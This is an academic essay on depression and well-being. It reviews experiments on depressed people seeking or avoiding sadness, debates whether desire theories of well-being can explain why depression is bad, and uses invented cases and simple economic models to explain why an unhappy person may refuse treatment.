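The research on low self-esteem also suggests that some people who have it don't try to feel better because they think they deserve to feel bad. Millgram and colleagues suggested that some depressed people may think so too, but didn't test this. Someone with this motive would want to be sad without expecting to benefit from it.

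### Turning away from good moods

A person can also stay sad by cutting good moods short. In *Choosing to Avoid the Positive?*, Millgram, Mizrahi Lakan and colleagues (2023) asked 38 depressed and 39 healthy students to recall events from their lives, such as a time when they felt loved. After each memory, the students chose whether to spend a minute dwelling on it or thinking about something neutral. When the memory was pleasant, the depressed students chose the neutral topic 51 per cent of the time, and the healthy students 31 per cent. In both groups, the more often students turned away from pleasant memories, the worse they felt afterwards.

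The researchers then repeated the task, but told everyone to choose whatever would make them feel better. This time the depressed students chose distraction from pleasant memories 21 per cent of the time and the healthy students 22 per cent. The depressed students evidently knew how to use a good memory to lift their mood, so a mistake about what would make them happier is unlikely to explain why they so often passed up the chance before the instruction. However, the instruction always came in the second round, so practice may account for some of the change.

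When the memory was unpleasant, the depressed students chose distraction about as often as the healthy students did (60 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent). The researchers had expected the depressed students to dwell on bad memories more, as depressed people do brood more than others in daily life. Millgram and colleagues take their result to suggest that much of this brooding is involuntary. If so, depressed people may have much more choice about letting go of a good memory than about holding on to a bad one.

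One possible reason people let go of a good memory is that good moods end. According to the contrast avoidance model, which psychologists first developed to explain constant worry, some people find a sudden drop in mood worse than a steady low mood, so they keep their mood low to avoid such drops. Suppose a woman's mood is usually 3 out of 10, and a friend's visit would raise it to 7 for an evening. If her mood then returned to 3, she would benefit from the visit without ever feeling worse than usual. But if the drop itself hurt and left her at 1 for the next two days, she might have good reason to say no.

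In *Dampening of Positive Affect Serves an Emotional Contrast Avoidance Function*, Bogaert, Segura-Vargas and colleagues (2025) tested whether people weaken their good moods for this reason. They asked 159 adults online how often they dampened a good feeling, for instance by telling themselves that it wouldn't last. People who were more uncomfortable with sharp changes in mood did this more, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and a general tendency to repetitive negative thinking. The link was modest, with this discomfort explaining a further 2.4 per cent of the variation on one measure of dampening and 7.5 per cent on another.

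Bogaert and colleagues also asked what people were trying to feel. Adding these goals to the analysis explained another 5.3 per cent of the variation on the first measure and 14.8 per cent on the second. So some dampening may come from fear of a drop in mood, and some from a weaker wish to feel good. But the participants were surveyed only once and were not a depressed group, so the results can't establish whether either motive causes dampening or how common these motives are in depression. Bogaert and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from a study in which people answered questions repeatedly during daily life. People with depression or an anxiety disorder were more likely to say that they deliberately focused on the negative to avoid a drop in mood, and they felt more vulnerable to one when they were happy.

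Someone who dampens good moods for this reason prefers a steady low mood to happiness that she expects to lose. She doesn't prefer sadness to happiness in general, and might gladly accept happiness that she thought would last.

### What people want on an ordinary day

Millgram and her colleagues also looked at daily life in their 2023 paper. For ten days, they sent four short surveys a day to the phones of 58 depressed and 62 healthy people. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 meant "not at all", the depressed participants rated their wish to feel sad or anxious at 1.48 on average, and the healthy participants rated theirs at 1.21. Their wish to feel happy or calm averaged 5.81, against 6.35 in the healthy group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The depressed participants did more to distract themselves from things that made them feel good, but they also did more to distract themselves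 from things that made them feel bad, which is hard to explain if they were content to feel bad.

Tuck, Taillon and Thompson (2026), in *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life*, found even less sign that depressed people have different aims for their feelings. They surveyed 179 adults five times a day for two weeks, each time asking about the event that had most changed their feelings. In 82 per cent of the surveys, on average, people had wanted to reduce their negative feelings, to keep or strengthen their positive ones, or both. People with more symptoms of depression had these goals about as often as others, but they found their feelings harder to manage and had less success.

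This seems to conflict with the 2015 reappraisal experiment, in which depressed students managed their feelings as well as the other students but more often tried to feel sad. The participants differed, however. Tuck and colleagues measured symptoms without diagnosing anyone, and only about 30 per cent of their sample scored high enough to suggest depression. They also counted how often people wanted to feel better, which could miss a difference in how strongly they wanted it. It may also be easier to think differently about a photograph than about a quarrel with one's husband. A depressed person could want to feel better nearly as much as anyone else and still fail more often, because the feelings she has to manage are harder to change.

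A small difference in what people want could still matter if it lasted. In their review, Millgram, Huppert and Tamir describe a study that measured students' desire for happiness and sadness three times, at intervals of one to twelve months, including during a stressful exam period. Each time, the depressed participants wanted happiness less and sadness more than the others. Depressed participants who wanted happiness less later made fewer attempts to reduce their bad feelings during the exam period, and had more severe symptoms. A weak desire for happiness may make depression worse, but it may also be a result of more severe depression.

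### From a piece of music to a life

In the three experiments that used the same six pieces, just over half of the depressed participants chose sad music, compared with between 13 and 32 per cent of the people without depression. The choice is therefore common in depression but not unique to it, and most of the women who explained it to Yoon and her colleagues didn't mention wanting to be sad. The reappraisal experiment is better evidence that some depressed people sometimes seek sadness for itself. But it compared two groups' averages over three sad pictures, so it doesn't show whether a few people wanted sadness strongly or many wanted it a little. None of the experiments found a depressed group that said it wanted sadness more than happiness.

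These choices have lower stakes than choices about how to live, and they offer different options. Someone who picks a sad piece of music is deciding about the next two and a half minutes, gives up nothing, and can't choose to get well instead. She can listen to Barber on a bad evening and still see her doctor in the morning. Ruth's refusals of treatment and of a new home affect years of her life. They also depend on how much effort she thinks a change would take and whether she believes it would work, which the experiments didn't measure.

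The motives could still apply to Ruth. After eleven years, she may hardly recognise herself in a cheerful person who sings in a choir. She may want quiet, and a choir is noisy. Or she may remember relapsing after an earlier recovery and not want to go through that again. Her refusals look the same in each case, but her friend could ask her the reason. If she wants quiet, she might accept a walk, but if she dreads a relapse, she might first want to know what would happen if the treatment stopped working.

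A taste for sad music doesn't show that someone will refuse help. About half of the depressed people in the Frankfurt experiment chose a sad piece, and all of them were patients at a clinic that treats depression.

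## Can a desire theory explain why depression is bad?

Many people with depression describe wanting hardly anything, which is different from wanting to be sad. The writer Andrew Solomon had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel. When his first one came out, to good reviews, he was depressed and felt nothing. Later even lunch seemed too much effort, because he would have to get the food out, put it on a plate, cut it up and chew it. His life was plainly going badly. According to a desire theory, though, a life goes badly when a person doesn't get what he wants, and Solomon seemed to want very little that he didn't have.

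### Too few desires

Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, quotes Solomon's account and bases an objection on the most severe cases. He starts from anhedonia, a symptom of depression with two forms. In motivational anhedonia, a person loses interest in doing things. In consummatory anhedonia, she no longer enjoys doing them. Some depressed people have only the motivational form, and still enjoy a friend's visit once it begins. When someone has both, Tully thinks the loss of enjoyment worsens the loss of interest. She sees a friend and gets no pleasure, so she expects less from the next visit, and in time she stops wanting to see him at all. If the same thing happened with everything she wanted, she would have no desires left.

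Tully believes this has happened to real people. Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps, described prisoners who lay on their bunks and no longer got up for roll call, meals or the washroom. Threats had no effect on them, and they didn't seem to feel punishment.

1. On a desire theory, a person's life goes badly only if she has frustrated desires.
2. Some severely depressed people have no desires.
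3. So, on a desire theory, their lives are not going badly.
4. Their lives are going very badly.
5. So desire theories are false.

He adds that a desire theorist would have to deny that freeing these prisoners would benefit them, or that beating them would harm them. Someone might say the same about the dead, but the prisoners were alive and aware of their surroundings.

The objection that Spaid (2020) develops in his doctoral dissertation applies to many more people, because it requires only that they want very little.

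1. On a desire theory, people are well off to the extent that they get what they want.
2. People with clinical depression want almost nothing, and they get nearly all of it.
3. So, on a desire theory, they are relatively well off.
4. They are not well off.
5. So desire theories are false.

On a desire theory, how well off people are depends on how we count their satisfied desires. Suppose Martin, who is depressed, has only one desire today, to stay in bed, and he satisfies it. Joan, who runs a school, has 50 desires. All these desires are equally strong.

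| | Satisfied | Frustrated | Net balance | Proportion satisfied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Martin, in bed | 1 | 0 | +1 | 100% |
| Joan, on an ordinary day | 30 | 20 | +10 | 60% |
| Joan, on a bad day | 20 | 30 | −10 | 40% |

If we count only satisfied desires, Joan is better off than Martin on both days. But this total ignores frustration, and would be the same if she had failed to get a thousand other things. If we go by the proportion, Martin has had a perfect day, which is absurd. Desire theorists usually take the net balance and give stronger desires more weight:

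$$W = \sum_i s_i - \sum_j f_j ,$$

where each $s_i$ is the strength of a satisfied desire and each $f_j$ the strength of a frustrated one. On this measure Martin does worse than Joan on an ordinary day, so Spaid's objection has less force than the proportions suggest. But Martin still does better than Joan on her bad day, and his score is above zero. Each further day in bed makes his life slightly better, and after eleven years he has gained about 4,000 points.

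A desire theorist can point out that Martin would have scored much higher if he had been well. This shows that depression has made him worse off than he could have been, but not that he is badly off. A millionaire who misses the chance of a second million is also worse off than he could have been. To explain why depression is bad in itself, a desire theorist has to find something that counts against Martin's life.

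### Does staying in bed count as a want?

One reply is to question whether Martin should get his one point. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "want". People want something in the behavioural sense if they are disposed to try to get it, and in the other sense only if it genuinely attracts them. Heathwood argues that only desires of genuine attraction affect well-being.

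He gives the example of a smoker who spends a month resisting intense cravings. At every moment, the smoker gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, but he is miserable all month. The desire theorist can explain this if the smoker was attracted to cigarettes and never to abstaining. The same distinction handles Parfit's case of the daily injection, which the addict feels driven to take but doesn't find appealing.

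Martin may be in a similar position. If he stays in bed without finding it at all appealing, his score falls from 1 to 0. He no longer counts as well off, which answers part of Spaid's objection, but he doesn't count as badly off either. If he does find the warmth and quiet appealing, his score stays at 1.

Heathwood's restriction makes Tully's objection harder to answer. Nothing would now count for a woman who still washes and eats but feels no attraction to anything, just as nothing counts for Frankl's prisoners. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, raises a related worry about milder anhedonia. People who feel little enthusiasm still pursue things, and it seems wrong that success or failure makes no difference to how well their lives go. Heathwood could answer that attraction comes in degrees and that mild anhedonia leaves some attraction.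 Either way, his restriction removes a benefit that Martin shouldn't have had but doesn't explain what is bad about Martin's life.

### Getting what one is averse to

Desire theorists usually explain ill-being as frustration, which is wanting something and not getting it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubted that this was enough, because someone who doesn't get what she wants has missed an improvement in her life, which is not in itself a harm.

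In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) replies by comparing two cloudy days. On the first you don't care about the weather, and on the second you want it to be sunny. If getting what you want is good for you, the first day is neutral, and the second seems worse. So the second day must contain something bad in itself, and the unfulfilled desire is an obvious candidate.

Heathwood tentatively prefers another candidate. Someone who wants sun will very probably dislike the cloud, and it may be bad for her because she gets something she is averse to. He argues that an aversion is not just a desire for something not to happen. An animal with a very simple mind could hate a smell without being able to imagine its absence, so it could have the aversion without the desire. People can also have the desire without the aversion. Heathwood imagines a train passenger who hears a rumour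 of free beer and hopes it is true, but isn't at all disappointed when it turns out to be false. If the passenger is no worse off for having hoped, then frustration is bad for people only when aversion comes with it.

A person who wants almost nothing can still be averse to many things. Martin may hate waking up, the thoughts he has at night, and above all the way he feels. If his aversion to how he feels has a strength of 10, his score for the day is 1 − 10 = −9. This answers Spaid's objection well in cases where the person feels miserable, and it doesn't assume that Martin wants more than he seems to.

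Ventham argues in *Reflective Blindness, Depression and Unpleasant Experiences* that an experience is unpleasant because the person having it has a certain kind of desire about it, and she defends this view against supposed counterexamples involving depression. If she is right, a desire theory would cover every case of felt misery, because anyone who feels miserable has a desire that the theory can count.

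Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, use aversion to defend a related theory, on which people do well by achieving their goals. Aversion lets them explain why pain and nausea are bad in themselves, and not just a lack of something good. Goals may also help with Spaid's objection. A father can keep the goal of bringing up his daughter well through months in which he feels little desire to do anything, and on this theory his failure to pursue it would make his life go worse.

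Frankl's prisoners seemed averse to nothing, not even being hit. If they were as indifferent as they seemed, appealing to aversion doesn't answer Tully's objection. Tiberius and DeYoung accept that someone so depressed that she has no goals or desires is a separate problem for their theory.

### Wanting something and being unable to act

Tully infers that depressed people have lost their desires partly from how little moves them to act. Mariqueo-Russell objects that desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Someone who forgets to pay a credit card bill still wants to avoid the fine, and a driver who shouts at a stranger may be acting on a desire that hardly matters to him a minute later. Depression may make people less likely to act on their desires without weakening the desires themselves.

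One man's account of his depression supports this. He knew that his son's wedding would be emotional and that strong emotion made him worse, so he had electroconvulsive therapy beforehand, although he had always hated the idea. On the day, he couldn't get out of bed, which he said broke his heart. He surely wanted to go, and the obvious reason for his heartbreak is how much he wanted to.

The philosopher Brendan de Kenessey describes something similar in *Depression and the Good* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He was baffled to read that severely depressed people want nothing. When he lay in bed unable to move, he desperately wanted to get up and live normally again, but felt as if someone had handcuffed him to the bedposts.

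If Martin is like these two men, he wants far more than to stay in bed. Suppose he also wants to be well, with a strength of 10, and to see his daughter, with a strength of 5. His score is then 1 − 15 = −14. Spaid's premise that depressed people want almost nothing is false for people like him. Ruth, who sincerely wants to be well but turns down each offer of help, may be another example.

A critic could say that the father stayed in bed because his aversion to going was stronger than his wish to go. In a doctoral thesis, *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (2023), Mariqueo-Russell answers that it is simpler to believe the father's own account than to add an aversion he never mentioned. Many depressed people who can't get up also report a lack of motivation, not a dislike of getting up. This answer seems to fit those reports, but people may not always be able to tell whether they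 lack motivation or feel an aversion.

The reply raises a problem for measuring preferences. Harsanyi judged how strongly people want things by the risks they take to get them. If depression keeps people's actions from reflecting how strongly they want things, his method will misjudge their desires, and an observer will have to rely on what they say.

What depressed people say doesn't always help the desire theorist. Spaid imagines a woman, Jane, who knows that she is depressed and that an effective treatment would restore her ordinary desires and pleasures. She refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing and sees no point in wanting things again. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that Jane may have a desire to be badly off, perhaps because depression has given her a low opinion of her own worth. On this account, she gets one thing she wants but goes without other things she wants more.

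The philosopher Ben Bradley found a paradox in the desire to be badly off. Suppose that Jane's desire to be badly off has a strength of 10, and her other desires, all frustrated, add up to 6. If she is badly off, that desire is satisfied and her well-being is 10 − 6 = +4, so she isn't badly off. But if she isn't badly off, that desire is frustrated too and her well-being is −10 − 6 = −16, so she is badly off. A desire theorist can't give her a consistent level of well-being. Mariqueo-Russell mentions the paradox and leaves it to others to solve.

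A simpler difficulty is that Jane says she doesn't care about the outcome. Mariqueo-Russell can't easily set her account aside after relying on the father's own account of what he wanted. In the experiments on sadness, no depressed group said it wanted sadness more than happiness, so a general desire to be badly off is probably unusual. A desire theorist can give a better reply by appealing to aversion. If Jane feels wretched and hates feeling that way, her life is going badly, whatever she thinks of the treatment.

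### When the desires disappear

De Kenessey traces his own depression to a desire he couldn't satisfy. He wanted to be known as a great philosopher, like Kant or Plato, and couldn't accept that this wasn't going to happen. He cites the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who thinks low mood evolved to stop people wasting effort on hopeless projects. Nesse found many of his depressed patients trapped in pursuing goals they couldn't reach. A desire theorist can easily explain why such people are badly off.

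But suppose a man whose only strong desire is frustrated, giving him a score of −10, becomes more ill until he wants nothing. His score rises to 0, so a desire theorist has to count this as an improvement even though his illness has become worse. Mariqueo-Russell comes close to accepting the result, since someone with no desires seems better off than someone with many frustrated ones. Tully treats it as obvious that severe depression is worse than mild depression.

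Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only in depression without any feeling, which affects far fewer people. Yu thinks even these people plausibly still have desires, in the form of dispositions to act or feel in certain ways that depression keeps from showing. Similarly, a sleeping mother still wants her children to be safe, although she isn't feeling or doing anything about it. Yu holds that it is bad for depressed people when these masked desires are frustrated. This would answer both objections, since Martin and Frankl's prisoners would have many frustrated desires that nobody could see.

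Tully considered this reply before Yu defended it. He imagines being mildly depressed and losing his taste for lasagne, his favourite food. A friend makes it to cheer him up, and he can taste it but gets no pleasure from it. If his desire for lasagne were only masked, the meal should benefit him, but it doesn't seem to. Nor does it seem to harm him if the friend has to work late and can't cook. Solomon's case raises the same difficulty about something more important. If he still had his desire to publish a novel, he got what he had wanted all his life, and a desire theorist would have to say that this was very good for him even though he felt nothing about it at the time.

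Mariqueo-Russell has a good answer to this, which is that many desires have two parts. Someone who wants lasagne usually wants both to eat it and to enjoy it, so if he can't enjoy it, he doesn't get what he wants by eating it. Similarly, Solomon had presumably wanted to be glad about his novel as well as to see it in print. If many desires are like this, the loss of pleasure frustrates a great many of them, which makes Yu's reply much stronger. The answer also brings the desire theory closer to hedonism, because satisfying a large share of people's desires then requires pleasure.

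It is less clear that the desires always survive. Defenders of the view that depression masks desires point out that most desires return when people recover, which would be surprising if people had to rebuild them from nothing. Tully replies that some never return, and that recovery is often slow enough for people to rebuild the others. He also suggests that brain damage could destroy whatever a desire depends on, leaving nothing to mask. Yu's reply would not work for a person in that condition.

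A desire theorist might instead count desires that people used to have, but Tully argues that someone who once wanted to be an astronaut and no longer cares isn't harmed by not becoming one. Another option is to count second-order desires, such as wanting to want things again. But animals and small children can also be depressed, and they probably don't have second-order desires. Counting what people would want if they were better informed may not help either, because someone who cares about nothing might still want nothing after learning more.

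A desire theorist can answer part of Tully's objection more simply. If the prisoners were freed and recovered, they would come to want things and get some of them, so freedom would benefit them by improving their later lives. Mariqueo-Russell similarly argues that severe depression harms people by depriving them of desires they could have formed and satisfied. But this shows only that the prisoners were worse off than they could have been. A desire theorist still can't say that they were in a bad state at the time, or that a beating with no later effects would have harmed them.

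Mariqueo-Russell responds to this remaining problem by arguing that a good theory has to give the right answer in typical cases of harm, and that a person with no desires is far from typical. Frankl's prisoners may also still have had desires, since he was judging from the outside. The father who missed the wedding would also have looked as if he didn't care. Hedonists face the same problem. If the prisoners felt nothing, they had no unpleasant experiences, and a hedonist would have to give them a score of zero too.

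### A miserable life that someone wants

A desire theorist can explain why Ruth's life is going badly by counting her wish to be well and her aversion to how she feels. Explaining what is wrong is harder when someone wants the life that makes her miserable. Clare, another invented example, lives alone on a remote farm and has felt wretched most days for years. After thinking carefully about moving and getting treatment, she has decided that a solitary, sombre life is the right one for her. She is strongly attracted to this life, and she has it. Unlike the painter who turned down accountancy and put up with misery so that he could paint, Clare has no further project that her misery serves.

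Most of the replies no longer help in Clare's case. Heathwood's restriction doesn't exclude her desire, because her life genuinely attracts her. Mariqueo-Russell and Yu would need to find a stronger desire that she can't act on or can't feel, but she has none, and she has no unfulfilled goals either. But she can want her life as a whole and still hate how she feels each day, so a desire theorist can count that aversion against her life.

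Whether Clare's aversion to feeling wretched counts for enough depends on how the desire theorist adds things up. If living as she does gives her 10 points a day and the aversion takes away 12, the daily sum is negative and her life is going badly, although she approves of it. Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, meaning preferences about a whole life or a large part of one, partly to avoid saying that the addict would benefit from his daily injections. On that version, Clare's life is going well because she prefers it overall. Heathwood keeps the daily sum and deals with the addict by appealing to genuine attraction, so he can conclude that Clare is badly off. But if her aversion took away only 8 points a day, he would have to conclude that she was doing well.

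Some people will accept this because Clare knows what the misery is like and wants her life more than she minds being miserable. Others will think that years of misery make a life bad even if the person living it would choose it again. A desire theorist can agree with the second group only by accepting that something other than Clare's attitudes helps determine what is good for her.

For a hedonist, Clare's life is going badly because it contains far more unpleasant than pleasant experience. The hedonist doesn't need to compare her aversion with her approval, since her approval counts only if it gives her pleasure. This also leaves the view open to an objection. If a drug made Clare cheerful and left her living in a way she had always despised, a hedonist would have to say that it had made her life better, however firmly she had rejected it beforehand.

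An objective list theorist's verdict depends on the list. Clare lacks friendship and enjoyment, which appear on most lists, but she may have knowledge and achievements that make her life better. To conclude that her life is bad, and not just short of good things, the theorist also needs a list of bad things, such as suffering and loneliness. This can't simply be a list of missing goods. Heathwood points out that if ignorance were bad in itself, everyone's life might be infinitely bad, because there are infinitely many truths nobody will ever know. With a suitable list of bad things, the theorist can say that Frankl's prisoners were very badly off even if they wanted and felt nothing, as Tully suggests.

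The drawback is that things can be good for Clare even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. De Kenessey's account of depression suggests a way to reduce this drawback. He visited the Grand Canyon on a school choir trip during his first episode of depression, and the view looked to him like a painted backdrop. He thinks depression had taken away his ability to appreciate good things, and that appreciating them matters more than wanting them. If de Kenessey is right, Solomon's novel could have been a good thing that Solomon was too ill to appreciate, and he needed to recover that ability.

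Another possibility is a hybrid theory, on which something benefits a person only if it has objective value and she has a favourable attitude towards it (*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*). A hybrid theorist can deny that Clare benefits from getting a life of solitary misery, because such a life has no value. But the theory also implies that friends wouldn't benefit her unless she came to want or like having them, and that a prisoner who cared about nothing couldn't benefit from anything until he began to care again.

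## How can someone be unhappy and still prefer not to change?

Ruth and Clare are both unhappy, and both turn down every change other people offer them. Each is in an unhappy equilibrium, a condition in which a person is unhappy and, judging from within it, prefers it to every change on offer. Economists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody in it sees a reason to act differently. The word doesn't imply that the person is calm or content.

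A short formula helps to separate the possible reasons for a refusal. Suppose Ruth's doctor offers her a treatment. Let $p$ be the chance she gives it of working, $B$ the value she puts on the result, and $C$ the cost to her of going through with it. She accepts if

$$pB > C .$$

If $B$ is 20 and $C$ is 4, she will accept the treatment as long as she thinks it has more than a one in five chance of working. If she refuses, her doctor can't tell why from the refusal alone. She may wrongly believe that the treatment would fail, which makes $p$ too low. The treatment may really be hard on her at first, which makes $C$ high. Depression may have changed what she wants, so that $B$ is low while she is ill. Or $B$ may be low because getting well would conflict with her values or her idea of who she is. What would change her answer depends on her reason for refusing.

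### A belief she never tests

The economists de Quidt and Haushofer (2016), in *Depression for Economists*, built a model in which a person becomes too pessimistic and then stays that way because of how she acts. Each month, a woman decides how hard to work. Low effort pays a known amount, $\bar{A}$. High effort pays an amount $A$ that depends on her ability, which she doesn't know, and luck raises or lowers what she earns. If she expects high effort to pay $\mu$ on average, she works hard only when $\mu$ is greater than $\bar{A}$. After a month of hard work in which she earns $y$, she revises her expectation:

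$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + k\,(y - \mu) .$$

Here $k$ is the share of the surprise that she attributes to her ability rather than to luck. It is larger when she is unsure of her ability and thinks luck matters little.

Suppose she would earn 4 with low effort and an average of 6 with high effort, and she correctly expects 6 from high effort. Then she works hard but has a terrible month and earns 1. If she attributes half of the shortfall to herself, her expectation falls to 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, which is less than 4, so she switches to low effort. Low effort earns her 4 whatever her ability is, so she never finds out that 3.5 is too low. If she had attributed only a quarter of the shortfall to herself, her expectation would have fallen to 4.75. She would have kept working hard, and later months would gradually have corrected her expectation.

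This fits research that de Quidt and Haushofer cite, in which depression was particularly likely to follow setbacks that people thought were under their control. They also stress that nobody in the model chooses to be depressed. Bad luck starts the depression, and everything the woman does afterwards is reasonable given her beliefs.

Game theorists call this trap a self-confirming equilibrium. In *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a woman who repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow, but she doesn't know this and learns only whether she has won. She keeps betting on green and wins about 39 per cent of the time. Since that is more than a third, she may conclude that green is the most common colour. Her results fit this belief,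 but she would win half the time if she bet on black.

Ruth's view of the choir could be similar. If she is sure that she would sit in silence and go home feeling worse, she stays at home, where she can't find out whether she was right. A more curious person might go once to find out. But De Quidt and Haushofer point out that even a curious person won't think the experiment is worth the trouble if she is pessimistic enough.

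Someone who refuses for this reason would accept if she came to believe the change would work. She could learn this by trying it, or from somebody she trusts. A later chapter, *Depression through the Lens of Economics* (de Quidt and Haushofer, 2018), suggests that cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard talking treatment for depression, may work partly this way. Therapists encourage patients to do things they have been avoiding, which gives them a chance to see that they were too pessimistic.

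One good evening might not change Ruth's mind. The psychologist Tobias Kube writes in *What's going on in depression to make negative beliefs so sticky?* that negative beliefs in depression persist even when people meet evidence against them. Ruth might enjoy the choir and decide that the others were only being kind. In the model's terms, she would be putting bad results down to herself and good ones down to luck. De Quidt and Haushofer themselves doubt that ordinary learning could produce lasting depression, because an adult has had decades to find out what her efforts achieve, and one bad month should hardly change her mind. They suggest that depressed people may give too much weight to recent bad news.

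Evidence from therapy supports the model only in part. Bhat, de Quidt and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Run Effects of Psychotherapy on Depression, Beliefs, and Economic Outcomes*, followed up two trials in India in which researchers had randomly assigned 775 depressed adults to brief therapy or a comparison group. Four to five years later, those offered therapy were 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed. They were also less likely to see themselves as failures, as the model predicts. But when Bhat and colleagues gave participants a new kind of work and told them how they were doing, therapy made people less overconfident rather than more hopeful. It didn't increase employment either, though most participants were women who may have had other obstacles to finding work. So therapy can relieve depression and change what people believe about themselves without making them expect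 to achieve more in their work.

### A cost that comes first

Ruth may be right about the treatment and still refuse it, because the unpleasant part comes first. A new antidepressant can cause side effects before it does any good. If she moved to her sister's town, she would have to pack up her flat and say goodbye to people long before she felt at home there.

Suppose she rates the first month's side effects at −10 and the later benefits, allowing for the chance that the drug fails, at 16. Like many people, she gives extra weight to the present, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. Starting today is then worth −10 + 8 = −2 to her, so she says no. Starting in three months is worth half of (−10 + 16), which is 3, so she says yes. Three months later the side effects are immediate, and she says no again. She could spend years sincerely intending to start treatment and turn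 it down every time.

Someone who refuses treatment for this reason will accept it if the early side effects are reduced enough. If the doctor could bring them down from 10 to 7, starting today would be worth 1 and Ruth would accept. More proof that the drug works wouldn't change her decision, since she already believes it does. She could also commit herself in advance. In *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, Dalton and Ghosal (2010) describe a saver who knows she will be tempted to spend her money early, so she chooses an investment that pays less but that she can't cash in. Ruth might similarly ask her sister to book the first appointment and drive her there.

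Refusing isn't always a mistake. If the side effects did 10 units of harm and the treatment did only 8 units of good, she would be right to refuse even if she gave the future its full weight.

### Wants that change with the illness

De Quidt and Haushofer considered whether false beliefs could also explain why depressed people lose interest in their friends and stop finding jokes funny. They decided that false beliefs couldn't, because depressed people often don't enjoy these things when they try them. Economists would describe this as a change in preferences. Ruth may be right when she says she wouldn't enjoy the choir this Thursday.

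Neither good evidence nor a lift to the rehearsal would then change her mind, but recovery would, and she might afterwards want to go every week. This doesn't help her decide whether to have the treatment, because she would start to value what it offers only once it had worked.

De Quidt and Haushofer find this account less useful to clinicians than the one based on beliefs, because it is unclear what causes such a change in preferences or how a therapist could reverse it directly. They also describe a mixture of the two, in which a person goes through a bad time when nothing gives her pleasure and wrongly concludes that she has lost the ability to enjoy things. She would refuse the choir because of a false belief about what she will want in the future, so evidence might help her.

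### A value that favours staying

Clare thinks that a solitary, sombre life is right for her. Suppose her doctor tells her, truthfully, that after treatment she would love company and be glad she had changed. She might answer that this is what she is afraid of. A kind person would say something similar about a pill that would make them cruel and happy about it.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist (2007) explains how such a want differs from most others. A man may want to marry only if he will still be glad of it once he is married, so he loses interest if he learns that he won't be. Ideals don't depend on that condition. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares.

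Clare would accept treatment only if she changed her mind about the ideal or the treatment were compatible with it. The painter who turned down accountancy might gladly accept a grant that let him go on painting. Clare might take a drug that relieved her misery if she could keep her farm and her solitude.

It can be hard to tell an ideal from a want that comes with an illness. A woman who believes she deserves to be unhappy may describe this as a principle, but no longer believe it once she recovers. It would help to know whether she held the same view before she became ill.

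A person may have several of these reasons at once. Suppose again that Ruth puts the burden of treatment at 4 and would normally value the result at 20. If she gives treatment a 10 per cent chance of working, it is worth only 2 to her and she refuses. If her doctor convinces her that the chance is 30 per cent, it is worth 6 and she should accept. But if depression has also halved the value she puts on getting well, it is worth only 3, and she still refuses. The doctor might conclude that her pessimism played no part in her refusal, when it was one of two reasons for it.

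### Judging a life from inside it

A preference utilitarian can deal fairly easily with a false belief by saying that Ruth has been misinformed and doesn't really prefer to stay ill. A change in what people want is harder to deal with, because a person may have one set of preferences while she is ill and another when she is well. The preference utilitarian then has to decide which set determines what is good for her.

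Bykvist sets out the problem in a grid. Each row stands for the life from which a person judges, and each column for the life she judges. A positive number means she favours that life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent. She prefers whichever life has the higher number in her row.

Nora, a hypothetical person, is depressed. She dislikes her life, but she dislikes the thought of a recovered life even more because she imagines it as full of people and obligations. If she recovered, she would love that life.

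| | The depressed life | The recovered life |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judging while depressed | −3 | −5 |
| Judging while recovered | −6 | 7 |

While she is depressed, Nora dislikes her life but still prefers to stay depressed, since −3 is higher than −5. If she recovered, she would prefer to stay well, since 7 is higher than −6. Unlike Nora, Ruth wants to be well, so the recovered life would have the higher number in both of her rows, and something else explains why she refuses each step towards it.

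In Bykvist's own example, which involves no unhappiness, a philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. If we go by the preferences he actually ends up with, whichever life he chooses is better for him, which doesn't help him decide. Nora's doctor would similarly have to say that staying ill was better for her if she refused treatment and recovering was better if she accepted.

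Bykvist looks for a stable answer, and begins with two principles that a desire theorist would find natural.

- A life is good for a person if, and only if, she favours it while she is living it.
- If she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she was living, the first life is better for her.

The two principles don't conflict in Nora's case. By the first, her recovered life would be good for her and her depressed life isn't. The second doesn't apply, because her preference changes with the life she leads. A conflict requires someone whose preference stays the same while his general enthusiasm changes. Suppose a man could live in a village or a city. In the village, not much appeals to him. Life in the city would make him keener on everything, including the village. The numbers are Bykvist's, but he doesn't attach a story to them.

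| | The village life | The city life |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judging from the village | 0 | −2 |
| Judging from the city | 8 | 6 |

1. In the village he is indifferent to his life, so by the first principle it isn't good for him.
2. In the city he favours his life, so by the first principle it is good for him.
3. A life that isn't good for him can't be better for him than one that is. So the village life isn't better for him than the city life.
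4. But he prefers the village life wherever he lives, since 0 is higher than −2 and 8 is higher than 6. By the second principle, the village life is better for him.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so at least one of the principles is false. The argument uses only whether he favours each life and which one he prefers, so it doesn't require comparing the strength of his feelings in the village and in the city.

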